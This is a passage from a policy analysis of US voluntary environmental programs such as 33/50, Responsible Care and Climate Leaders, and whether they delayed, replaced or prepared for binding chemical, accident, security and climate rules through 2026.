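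In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one company. They add that voluntary agreements may reduce companies' costs by giving them more flexibility. If flexibility halved the company's costs in the example, a 50 percent chance of the rule would be enough to get the full 100 tons.

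Agreements are harder to reach with several companies, because each hopes that the others will do enough to prevent the rule. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some firms still take part. Suppose ten firms would each lose $300,000 under the tax and could meet the target for $1.4 million in total. If five of them share the cost, each pays $280,000 and the other five pay nothing. None of the five will leave, because the remaining four would then have to pay $350,000 each and would prefer the tax.

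This model fits European negotiated agreements better than the EPA programs. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) explain in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* that the regulator in a traditional negotiated agreement promises not to make further rules. EPA instead offered members of 33/50 publicity and technical help. Brouhle and colleagues also argue that US agencies cannot credibly threaten new regulation because Congress limits their role in policymaking. That claim is too strong for pollutants EPA already had the power to regulate, such as those in metal finishers' wastewater, but it fairly describes greenhouse gases in 2002.

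Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that public voluntary programs may also be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. If so, the program does not replace a tax, because the government could not have passed one.

### Acting before a campaign begins

Companies can also act before anyone asks them to. Economists use the term "regulatory preemption" for voluntary action taken to prevent or weaken a binding rule. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies first decide how much to clean up, and the public then decides whether to spend money organizing and lobbying for a law. Companies clean up just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

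Suppose again that each ton avoided is worth $20,000 to the public. A campaign would cost $400,000 and lead to a law requiring a cut of 60 tons, worth $1.2 million, so the public would gain $800,000. Now suppose that companies cut 45 tons on their own, and that a campaign would then raise the total only to 65 tons. The extra 20 tons would be worth $400,000, no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets a cut worth $900,000 without paying for a campaign, which leaves it $100,000 better off than with the law, even though there is more pollution.

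This result depends on how voluntary cuts affect legislators. In the example, the cuts raised the total that a campaign could win from 60 tons to 65, but they might instead make legislators less willing to act. If companies cut 35 tons and a campaign could then raise the total only to 55, those cuts would be enough to prevent the campaign. The public would get $700,000, $100,000 less than it would have gained from the law. Maxwell and colleagues show that preemption benefits the public as long as lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

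Voluntary action also depends on how much it costs campaigners to organize. Companies can safely do nothing when a campaign is too expensive to mount, and they clean up more as campaigning becomes cheaper. But if it becomes very cheap, satisfying campaigners may cost companies so much that they fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for public campaigns could backfire by making companies abandon voluntary action.

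The model is too favorable to voluntary programs in at least two ways. It assumes companies cannot reverse their cleanup, for example because they have built it into their equipment, but members of 33/50 could drop their pledges at any time. It also treats all members of the public as identical, but people who live next to a plant may lose more from not having the law than they save by not campaigning, and the people who save the money may live elsewhere. In the model, even a successful campaign wins a weaker law than the ideal one, because most people who would benefit leave the lobbying to others.

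Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action by companies makes society worse off when the regulator would have negotiated an agreement, but better off when a binding rule is its only option. In their model, a company that cleans up early leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator makes less effort to get one passed. This weakens the threat behind any later agreement. In the first example, suppose the company cuts 20 tons before talks begin. The regulator's gain from the rule falls by 36 percent. If its effort and the chance of the rule fall in proportion, that chance drops from 25 to 16 percent. The company will then accept cuts of at most 44 tons in total, instead of 50.

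Voluntary action can also delay a binding rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how regulators, activists and companies interact over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delay saves a company money even if it expects the rule to come eventually. At an interest rate of 5 percent, putting off a $1 million cost by five years saves about $216,000. Distant goals make delay easier. Climate Leaders gave companies about two years to set a goal and another five to ten to meet it, so a regulator who waited for the results could have waited more than a decade.

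### Did the threat of regulation reduce toxic releases?

In the 1998 version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 Program. They compared states between 1987 and 1992, using releases of these chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of this pollution. They measured the threat of regulation by per-capita membership in the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A state with many members has people who care about pollution and belong to an organization that can lobby for them.

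Pollution might affect membership, for instance if environmentalists avoid living in dirty states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore replaced each state's actual membership with a prediction based on other traits, such as education and the Republican share of the vote. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases per dollar of shipments, and those releases also fell more over the period.

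Maxwell and colleagues also found that the states' release rates converged, with the dirtiest states improving most. Montana was the only state where the rate did not fall. They cautiously suggest that publication of the Toxics Release Inventory made campaigning cheaper almost everywhere, but not by enough in Montana to lower the rate. But Montana has so little manufacturing that a single large plant could have produced the same result.

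The link between membership and releases fits the theory, but there are other explanations. The seven industries are broad and each includes clean and dirty businesses, so well-educated states may have cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to lobbying. States with strong environmental groups may also have passed or enforced binding rules. Maxwell and colleagues say that regulation was not driving the reductions because the 17 chemicals were unregulated, but they overlook the treaty phase-out of two of the chemicals and the 1990 listing of all 17 as hazardous air pollutants.

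A larger limitation is that the study tested only whether companies clean up more when they face a greater threat of regulation. It did not test the other half of the theory, preemption, which is that their cleanup makes regulation less likely. Studies of whether strong environmental groups led firms to join 33/50 have the same gap.

### Does voluntary action reduce support for regulation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

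Because the researchers controlled what people learned about a program, these results avoid the selection problem that weakens most studies of voluntary programs. They suggest that 33/50, which only 13 percent of eligible companies joined, would have reduced support for regulation less than a program that covered a whole industry. The same would apply to Responsible Care, which left out most chemical firms, unless the public mistook the association for the whole industry.

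Lower support may not prevent a law. If support for a rule falls from 80 percent to 70, legislators may pass it anyway, but a fall from 55 to 45 could defeat it. People in an experiment also respond soon after reading about a program, whereas the public hears about a real one over many years, alongside news of spills, lawsuits and broken promises.

*How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which state legislators responded to a message from a constituent. Some of the messages referred to private politics, meaning attempts to change companies' behavior without going through government. These references made legislators of both parties less likely to engage with the constituent, and also made Republicans less likely to say they would take action or change their position. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators get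 less credit for change that comes about privately and may see themselves as less necessary.

By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) finds in two other experiments that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring that change can increase, although the effect depends on people's politics. Dana and Nadler had considered that an announcement might either lead people to conclude that companies are handling the problem or draw their attention to a problem that needs a law.

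These results do not necessarily contradict those of Malhotra and colleagues. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary program. A company that stops using a chemical shows that others can do without it, which is a reason to require them to stop too. But a company that halves its use of the chemical may convince people that a total ban is unnecessary. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, voluntary programs make it easier to pass rules that match what companies already do and harder to pass stricter ones.

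### How a program can prepare for a rule

To write a rule, a regulator needs to know who causes the pollution, how to measure it and what it costs to reduce. A voluntary program can provide some of this information. Climate Leaders, for example, required EPA to write guidelines for measuring a company's greenhouse gases and then to check whether companies could follow them. A regulator that later wanted to make reporting compulsory could build on that work. However, companies that volunteer may be better organized than others, so a method that works for them may be too difficult for the rest.

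Programs can also make a rule cheaper to meet. Brouhle and colleagues point out that researching a cleaner process may not be profitable for a single company, while a government agency can do the research once and share it with everyone. They mention an EPA partnership that encouraged companies to adopt processes that use much less sulfur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas. If such a process becomes cheap and familiar, companies have less reason to oppose a rule requiring it.

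Voluntary cuts alone may not have this effect. Suppose the company in the bargaining example has already cut 50 tons. Meeting the rule would now cost it another $750,000 instead of $1 million, a quarter less. But the remaining 50 tons are the expensive ones, and the public's net gain from the rule has fallen by three quarters, from $1 million to $250,000. The voluntary cut has therefore weakened the case for the rule more than it has weakened the company's opposition. To prepare for a rule, a program has to lower the cost of the cuts that companies have not yet made.

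Companies that have paid to clean up may also want their competitors to do the same. In Dawson and Segerson's type of agreement, participating firms bear the whole cost while their rivals pay nothing. A rule requiring everyone to meet the members' standard would cost members little extra and remove their rivals' advantage, so members with this motive would support it, but not a stricter rule. They may even prefer a weak rule. In a model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for bad rules so that they can benefit from looking like good citizens. A company's support for regulation is therefore better evidence that a voluntary program is preparing for a binding rule if the rule would require more than the company already does.

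### Telling the outcomes apart

| Outcome | Definition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The program preceded a rule | The program came first, and a binding rule on the same problem came later | Dates |
| It delayed the rule | The rule would have come sooner without the program | Officials had a plan for the rule and postponed it because of the program |
| It replaced the rule | The rule would have come without the program, but never did | Officials had a plan for the rule and dropped it because of the program |
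| It prepared for the rule | The rule came sooner, or was stricter, cheaper or better designed, because of the program | The rule uses the program's data or methods, or members helped to get it passed, and this made a difference |

Only the first outcome can be established from dates. The other three depend on what the government would have done without the program. A rule that follows a program did not necessarily result from it, because the same public concern may have caused both. Suppose an agency responds to a scandal by starting work on a program and a rule on the same day. If the program takes one year to set up and the rule takes eight, the program will come seven years earlier even if neither affects the other. A court decision, an election or a new scientific finding during those years may be the real reason for the rule.

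The absence of a rule is equally poor evidence that a voluntary program replaced one, because politicians may never have intended to pass it. A shelved government plan is better evidence. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several industrialized countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes, which looks like replacement. But they also say that governments were increasingly reluctant to tax or regulate companies for fear of harming production and jobs, so some might have dropped the taxes anyway. A suspended plan can also return, in which case the voluntary agreement delayed the tax rather than replacing it.

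Officials' explanations are useful but not always reliable. An agency that drops a rule because of its cost may credit the industry's voluntary efforts instead, and an industry association has reason to claim that its program made the rule unnecessary. Documents written before the decision are more trustworthy than speeches made afterward. Researchers can also compare similar pollutants, some covered by a program and others not, to see which the government regulated sooner. This comparison has a selection problem, because the pollutants agencies choose for a program tend to be ones they already want to regulate.

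A program can have more than one of these effects. For example, it might delay a rule by three years but produce data that allow the rule to cut emissions by 110 tons a year instead of 100. If the program cuts 20 tons a year during the delay, emissions over those three years are 240 tons higher than they would have been under the original rule. The stricter rule would take 24 years to make up the difference.

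## What toxic chemical rules followed 33/50 and Responsible Care?

The 33/50 Program came before many of the binding rules on its 17 chemicals, but it probably had little influence on them. Congress ordered the air pollution rules before the program began, a treaty ended most production of two of the chemicals, and EPA's recent bans come from a law that Congress passed 20 years after the program closed. Responsible Care came before the main federal rules on chemical accidents and plant security. It may have made the accident rules easier to meet and helped delay the security rules, but both effects have other plausible explanations.

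### Air pollution standards

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in November 1990, about three months before EPA sent the first 33/50 invitations. The amendments listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, including all 17 of the program's chemicals. They required EPA to write standards within ten years for every industry that released large amounts of these pollutants, based on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved.

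The standards and 33/50 covered much of the same pollution. About 70 percent of releases of the program's 17 chemicals went into the air, so Arora and Cason, in Resources, call it primarily a program for reducing toxic air pollution.

EPA issued several of the standards while 33/50 was still running, although Bi and Khanna write that firms expected them to start in 2000. EPA set standards for dry cleaners in 1993, chemical manufacturers and solvent cleaning machines in 1994, and chromium platers in January 1995. Existing plants generally had two or three years to comply, so most of these deadlines fell after the program ended.

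The program is therefore unlikely to have delayed the standards much. EPA finished the full set about four years late, more likely because it had to write standards for well over a hundred types of industrial operation than because of a small program for 17 chemicals.

A separate scheme in the 1990 amendments, the Early Reductions Program, did let companies delay compliance. A plant that cut its hazardous air pollutants by 90 percent before EPA proposed a standard could get six extra years to meet it. Companies could count the same cuts toward both this program and 33/50, although only the Early Reductions Program was enforceable. Skeptics suspected that firms were joining 33/50 to get extensions, but Arora and Cason found no evidence of this.

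Such a delay can be worth allowing if it leads plants to cut pollution early. Suppose a plant releases 100 tons a year and a standard would limit it to 5. If the plant cuts its releases to 10 tons four years before the standard takes effect, it prevents 360 tons of pollution. During the six-year extension, it releases 5 tons a year more than the standard allows, or 30 tons in total. The net reduction is 330 tons, unless the plant would have made the early cut anyway.

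33/50 was also a poor replacement for standards because its national goals applied to the total for all 17 chemicals. Solvents and other organic compounds made up most of that total, so the program could meet its goals without reducing every chemical. According to EPA's final report, releases and transfers rose 13 percent for cyanides and 29 percent for cadmium between 1990 and 1995, and did not fall for mercury.

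### The ozone phase-out

A 1990 amendment to the 1987 Montreal Protocol added carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane to the treaty, with phaseout deadlines of 2000 and 2005. Governments amended the treaty again in 1992 and moved both deadlines to January 1, 1996. The United States banned production of both chemicals by that date.

New evidence of damage to the ozone layer explains the second amendment's earlier deadline much better than 33/50 does. The program was running at the time, so rapid progress by American companies could in principle have encouraged governments to choose that deadline, but the decision also needed the agreement of many countries that had no such program.

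The ban had a large effect on 1,1,1-trichloroethane. Plants filed 4,219 reports on the chemical for 1990, 795 for 1995 and 390 for 1996. Releases and transfers fell by 9 percent between 1988 and 1990, then by 87 percent over the next five years.

Releases and transfers of carbon tetrachloride rose from 1.2 million pounds in 1995 to 2 million in 1996, the first year of the ban. The treaty still allows companies to make the chemical as a raw material for other products, such as refrigerants. EPA therefore still had reason to regulate it in 2024, although the United States had banned it from consumer products in 1970, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists.

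### EPA's 2024 rules

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows EPA to restrict or ban a chemical that poses an unreasonable risk. The agency rarely used this power after 1991, when a federal appeals court overturned most of its ban on asbestos. Congress strengthened the law in 2016. EPA must now review chemicals already in use and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains. In 2024 EPA issued rules on four chemicals that had been in 33/50.

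In May 2024, EPA published a rule banning most uses of **methylene chloride**, also called dichloromethane. Two companies, the Sierra Club, and the American Chemistry Council, which runs Responsible Care, challenged the rule in court. A year later, under a new administration, EPA stopped defending two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

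On September 15, 2026, the court struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, and sent the matter back to EPA. The judges found that EPA's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence and did not meet the law's requirement to use the best available science, according to the chemical regulation lawyer Bergeson (2026) in *The East Fork Decision*. The decision does not establish that the solvent is safe. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, EPA had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses it examined (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*).

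**Trichloroethylene** is a solvent used to clean metal parts and to make refrigerants. EPA's December 2024 rule bans every use but lets some continue for several years if companies protect their workers, according to AIHA's *Another Postponement for TCE Requirements* (2026). A court suspended the rule in January 2025 and lifted most of the suspension that March, so the ban itself is in effect.

EPA has postponed the worker protections for TCE several times, including to November 2025 and then to February 2026. It moved the date again to May 18, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Deferred TCE Compliance Deadline* (2026), and announced another postponement that month. Companies with an exemption could therefore keep using TCE without meeting the conditions EPA had attached.

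The court refused EPA's request to pause the case, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul* reports. Two labor organizations that had also sued withdrew in March 2026 because EPA planned to revise the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA's Revision* (2026). The case was still active in August, when states filed a brief defending the rule (California Attorney General, 2026).

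**Perchloroethylene**, also called tetrachloroethylene, is a solvent used in dry cleaning and metalworking. EPA's December 2024 rule bans all consumer uses and many commercial and industrial ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). For uses that remain legal, the rule limits the amount in workplace air to 0.14 parts per million, averaged over eight hours.

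**Carbon tetrachloride** has a stricter limit of 0.03 parts per million. EPA published the rule setting this limit on December 18, 2024, and opponents challenged it in seven appeals courts within a month (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Consolidation Order*, 2025). In September 2025, EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule (EPA, 2025).

In July 2026, EPA postponed the main workplace deadlines for perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Most companies now have until June 2027 to start monitoring the air and until September 2027 to meet the limits. Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, gives the original dates for perchloroethylene as December 2025 and March 2026, so both had passed when EPA formally extended them.

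EPA said the delay would not change the protection companies must eventually provide. But it planned to propose changes to both rules later in 2026, and had asked whether a different exposure limit would be more appropriate. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *EPA Extends Certain Compliance Dates for PCE and CTC Risk Management Rules*, report that courts had paused litigation over the carbon tetrachloride rule indefinitely and over the perchloroethylene rule until at least September 2026.

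The table shows the main rules on each chemical since 1990, when Congress listed all 17 as hazardous air pollutants. The quantities are national releases and transfers in millions of pounds, from EPA's final report on 33/50.

| Chemical | 1990 | 1995 | Main federal rules since the 1990 listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | 2.9 | 1.2 | Production ban, 1996; workplace rule, 2024, now under reconsideration |
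| 1,1,1-Trichloroethane | 182.4 | 24.5 | Solvent cleaning standard, 1994; production ban, 1996 |
| Dichloromethane (methylene chloride) | 112.9 | 71.0 | Solvent cleaning standard, 1994; ban on most uses, 2024, struck down in September 2026 |
| Trichloroethylene | 44.0 | 27.2 | Solvent cleaning standard, 1994; ban, 2024, in effect but with worker protections postponed |
| Tetrachloroethylene (perchloroethylene) | 28.0 | 11.9 | Dry cleaning standard, 1993; solvent cleaning standard, 1994; partial ban and workplace limit, 2024, now under reconsideration |
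| Chloroform | 26.4 | 12.7 | Chemical manufacturing and solvent cleaning standards, 1994 |
| Benzene | 30.1 | 11.7 | Chemical manufacturing standard, 1994 |
| Toluene | 294.5 | 168.9 | Chemical manufacturing standard, 1994 |
| Xylenes | 177.5 | 119.4 | Chemical manufacturing standard, 1994 |
| Methyl isobutyl ketone | 34.4 | 24.0 | Chemical manufacturing standard, 1994 |
| Methyl ethyl ketone | 156.9 | 77.1 | Chemical manufacturing standard, 1994; removed from the list of hazardous air pollutants, 2005 |
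| Chromium | 63.2 | 51.5 | Chromium plating standard, 1995 |
| Lead | 78.6 | 44.7 | Standard for smelters that recycle lead, 1995 |
| Mercury | 0.24 | 0.24 | Power plant standard, 2012 |
| Nickel | 22.8 | 14.3 | Limits in standards for individual industries |
| Cadmium | 1.8 | 2.4 | Limits in standards for individual industries |
| Cyanides | 8.5 | 9.7 | Limits in standards for individual industries |

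### Did 33/50 affect the 2024 rules?

Nearly 30 years passed between the end of 33/50 and EPA's rules on the four solvents. The weakness of the old law explains this delay better than any loss of urgency that the program may have caused. EPA lost its asbestos case in the same year that 33/50 began, and it then made little use of its power to ban chemicals of any kind until Congress changed the law.

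33/50 also could not have replaced the 2024 rules, because it dealt with releases and waste, while the rules mainly protect workers and consumers who breathe in a chemical or get it on their skin. A factory could keep its outdoor releases low by capturing solvent vapor at the chimney and still expose the people working beside an open tank.

33/50 more plausibly prepared for the rules by helping companies find substitutes. Arora and Cason suggest that safer substitutes made it easier even for non-members to cut their releases. Reports on dichloromethane fell from 1,455 for 1990 to 998 for 1995, so hundreds of plants apparently stopped using it in large amounts. A later ban would have affected those plants little. But they may have switched because of the coming air pollution standards, and the companies still using these solvents in 2024 were probably the ones that found them hardest to replace.

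EPA says the main purpose of the 33/50 program was to demonstrate whether voluntary partnerships could achieve reductions "more quickly than would regulations alone." So it was designed to supplement regulation, not to collect evidence for a future rule. The court that struck down the methylene chloride rule wanted better evidence of risk. Data on releases would have provided little of that evidence, but a program that measured workers' exposure might have helped a great deal.

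The recent delays also have better-documented causes. For perchloroethylene, EPA cited companies' difficulty in meeting requirements for several chemicals at once. For carbon tetrachloride, companies had told EPA that no method could reliably measure such low concentrations during short tasks. EPA did not cite voluntary action as a reason for the delays.

### Responsible Care and accident prevention

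Two federal rules address many of the same issues as Responsible Care's codes on process safety and emergency response. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 rule requires companies to study what could go wrong, train workers and investigate accidents at workplaces that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. EPA's 1996 rule added protection for people outside the plant by requiring companies to estimate how far the worst possible accident could reach and file a plan for managing the risk.

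The American association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, before Congress ordered both rules in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, so the program had not persuaded legislators that binding rules were unnecessary. Accidents gave Congress a strong reason to act whatever the industry promised. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers.

Responsible Care may have prepared its members for the rules. By 2002, laws covered most of the program's original activities, so members had agreed to many of them before the law required it. A company that already studied its hazards and planned for emergencies would have found the rules cheaper to meet. The overlap does not show that regulators copied the program's codes, because chemical engineers and the oil industry had also published process safety guidelines before 1992, and everyone was responding to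 the same disasters.

EPA strengthened its accident rule in January 2017, after a fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013. It removed most of the new requirements in 2019, restored and extended many of them in 2024, and announced in 2025 that it would reconsider them. Changes of administration fit these dates much better than Responsible Care does, since Responsible Care was in place throughout and cannot by itself explain why the rule became stricter in some years and weaker in others.

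### Plant security

If Responsible Care delayed any regulation, it was most likely the rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, senators proposed a bill that would have required chemical plants to assess their vulnerability and consider safer chemicals and processes. The industry association that runs Responsible Care opposed the bill. In 2002 the association added a security code to the program, which required members to assess their own plants. A Senate committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not authorize binding security rules until 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued them in 2007.

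The security code let opponents of the bill argue that companies were already acting, which may have contributed to the delay. But the bill also faced other objections, especially to government involvement in companies' choice of chemicals. Showing that the code was decisive would require evidence that it changed senators' minds.

The code also had some influence on how companies complied with federal rules. The Coast Guard accepted it as one way for members to meet port security requirements, which gave them regulatory credit for Responsible Care, but only at waterfront plants.

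The 2007 security rules lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew them. Responsible Care's code remained in effect but did not replace the rules, because it applied only to the association's members, while the federal program had covered about 3,200 sites of many kinds. The association itself had asked Congress to renew the rules.

### Chemical safety law and lobbying

Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, 28 years after Responsible Care began. The association supported the reform because companies wanted a national system that would restore public confidence in their products and limit states' power to set different rules. They could have wanted this without Responsible Care, so the association's support does not show that the program made the industry more willing to accept regulation.

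The American Chemistry Council also contested rules made under a law it had supported. It was among those that challenged the methylene chloride rule. It joined the manufacturers Chemours and Olin in asking EPA to raise the workplace limit for carbon tetrachloride from 0.03 to 1.5 parts per million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemours, Olin Urge EPA to Relax Feedstock Chemical's Limit* (2025). They argued that the strict limit threatened the supply of refrigerants that do less harm to the climate. The industry could have made this argument without Responsible Care.

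There is better evidence that the industry hoped Responsible Care would weaken demands for regulation. In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) studied the program, mainly in Australia but also in the United States. He describes it as an attempt to improve the industry's image and "take the heat out of demands for stricter government regulation." He also quotes the criminologist John Braithwaite, who warned that self-regulation is sometimes "a strategy to give the government an excuse for not doing its job."

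Gunningham thought Responsible Care was more than public relations. Large companies had learned that they could not restore their reputation through advertising while plants kept exploding, so they needed real improvements from the whole industry. But small companies had less to gain and often had the worst problems, which made it hard for the large companies to offer the program as a full substitute for law. In Australia, an association that represented many smaller firms withdrew, citing the cost and the risk that a code on the public's right to information would force its members to reveal commercial secrets.

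Gunningham therefore recommended that government and outside groups help oversee the program. Binding rules would then apply to companies that refused to join, and members would have some assurance that their competitors were doing their part. On this view, the large companies behind Responsible Care had reasons both to want some regulation and to resist it. This fits the later record of the American association, which backed the 2016 law and the renewal of the security rules but fought individual limits on its members' products.

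## What climate and energy rules followed Climate Leaders and Energy Star?

After Climate Leaders, the federal government required large emitters to report their greenhouse gas emissions and limited emissions from vehicles and power plants. These rules resulted more from a Supreme Court ruling and an order from Congress than from the program. Energy Star is more closely connected to binding rules. Federal minimum standards for some appliances have risen to levels that the label once required, and many cities use an Energy Star tool to carry out their building laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration has repealed the vehicle limits and most of the power plant limits. It also planned to end Energy Star, but the program survived.

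### From voluntary goals to mandatory reporting

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He dropped the promise in March 2001, and in February 2002 he announced a voluntary approach that included Climate Leaders. The next year EPA rejected a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act didn't authorize such limits, and that they would be unwise even if it did.

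Massachusetts, other states and environmental groups challenged that decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, so EPA had to base its decision on whether they endanger the public. In December 2009, under President Obama, the agency concluded that they do. This endangerment finding was "the direct result" of the ruling, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The finding required EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, starting with 2012 models.

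The reporting rule originated separately, in a spending law that Bush signed in December 2007. The law ordered EPA to collect emissions reports from across the economy. EPA published the rule in October 2009, and companies had to start collecting data on January 1, 2010. In many industries, a facility has to report only if it emits at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

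In a September 2010 letter, EPA told Climate Leaders members that it would phase out the program over the coming year. EPA (2010) said that states and private organizations now ran climate programs "robust enough" to serve the members, that the new reporting rule was in effect, and that closing the program would free resources to help companies learn from the data collected under the rule. EPA encouraged members to move to other programs but would endorse only those run by states.

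Many members were angry. Futran reports that the staff who ran the program had no say in the decision and members received the letter about a month before their annual meeting. Some said they kept their plane tickets so they could "yell at EPA in person." Several people told Futran that the new administration wanted to look tougher on industry and preferred regulation to voluntary programs. These impressions come from a small group but are consistent with the reasons EPA gave.

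The reporting rule made companies measure their emissions but, unlike Climate Leaders, did not ask them to set a reduction goal. EPA was relying on states and private organizations to take over goal-setting.

### Did Climate Leaders shape the reporting rule?

EPA told members that Climate Leaders had "helped to inform" the reporting rule, but it did not specify which parts of the rule came from the program. The claim is plausible because the agency had spent years reviewing company inventories, but EPA also had good reason to flatter members whose program it was closing.

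According to Futran, EPA based the program's accounting methods on a protocol developed by two private organizations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. EPA could have used that protocol to write a rule without running a voluntary program.

The program and the rule also cover different emissions. Climate Leaders members added up emissions across the whole company, including those from generating the electricity they bought. The rule mostly covers direct emissions from individual facilities, along with suppliers of fuels and certain gases. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 stores that each emit 200 tons a year from heating. Its Climate Leaders inventory would include all 200,000 tons, but no store would come close to the rule's 25,000-ton threshold.

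The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments had already set a binding precedent for power plants, the largest industrial source of carbon dioxide, by requiring most large plants to monitor and report how much they emitted. Climate Leaders may have made the reporting rule somewhat easier to write, but there is no good evidence that the rule would have come later or been weaker without the program.

### Did voluntary programs replace limits before 2009?

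Officials used voluntary programs to justify not setting limits. When EPA rejected the vehicle petition in 2003, it argued that voluntary programs were already an effective response to global warming. The Supreme Court included this argument in a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate" and ruled that none of them excused EPA from deciding whether greenhouse gases were dangerous.

The limits might not have come sooner without the programs. Bush abandoned his promise to regulate power plants 11 months before Climate Leaders opened, so the program cannot have caused that decision. EPA's main argument in 2003, that it lacked legal authority, did not depend on the existence of voluntary programs. After losing in court, the administration could no longer use voluntary programs as a legal excuse, but it still left office without making an endangerment finding.

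Climate Leaders therefore looks more like a result of the administration's opposition to limits than a reason there were none. This fits Lyon's suggestion that governments turn to voluntary programs when political opposition rules out stronger measures. The program could still have weakened support for limits in Congress, as one would expect from the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it changed any votes.

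### The climate rules in late 2026

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered EPA to review the endangerment finding. The agency proposed to repeal it that August and received more than 570,000 public comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed the finding along with all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

Health and environmental groups filed the lead lawsuit against the repeal six days later, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties followed in March, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The challengers argue that EPA based the final rule on technical analysis that the public never had a chance to comment on. In July they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could reconsider, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026),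 a blog post critical of the challengers. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for the main arguments. The repeal remains in effect while the case continues.

A different section of the Clean Air Act covers power plants. On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed most of the limits it had adopted in 2024, including those based on carbon capture at coal plants and new gas plants. It also proposed to repeal all the remaining greenhouse gas limits for fossil-fuel power plants. EPA (2026) argues that carbon capture was not available at the scale and pace the 2024 rule required. The main deadlines for cutting emissions were in 2030 or later, so EPA repealed the requirements before they had forced plants to install the equipment.

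The reporting rule is still in force, but EPA has not collected emissions data for 2025. About 8,200 large emitters must report each year, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories and to suspend it until 2034 for much of the oil and gas industry. EPA has not finalized that proposal, but it has postponed the March 2026 deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first to October 2026 and then to March 10, 2027. EPA says the second delay gives it more time to consider comments and lets companies benefit from any changes it makes to the 2025 requirements. Some companies may therefore never have to report their 2025 emissions.

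Many businesses want to keep at least part of the rule. They told EPA that the data help them comply with foreign laws and show customers that American products have low emissions, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Companies that have already paid to set up a reporting system also have less to gain from repeal.

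States could preserve some of the reporting. At least nine have programs that draw on the federal methods. California's regulation copies a specific dated version of the federal rule, so a repeal would not change it. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities refer to the federal rule without specifying a version, and could become obsolete if EPA repeals it. New York adopted its own reporting program in December 2025, partly to protect against a federal repeal, but the first reports are not due until June 2027, so states may not be able to fill the gap immediately.

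EPA closed Climate Leaders, a voluntary program, in 2010, partly because the agency had a binding federal rule. It now proposes to end most of that rule.

### How a label can lead to a minimum standard

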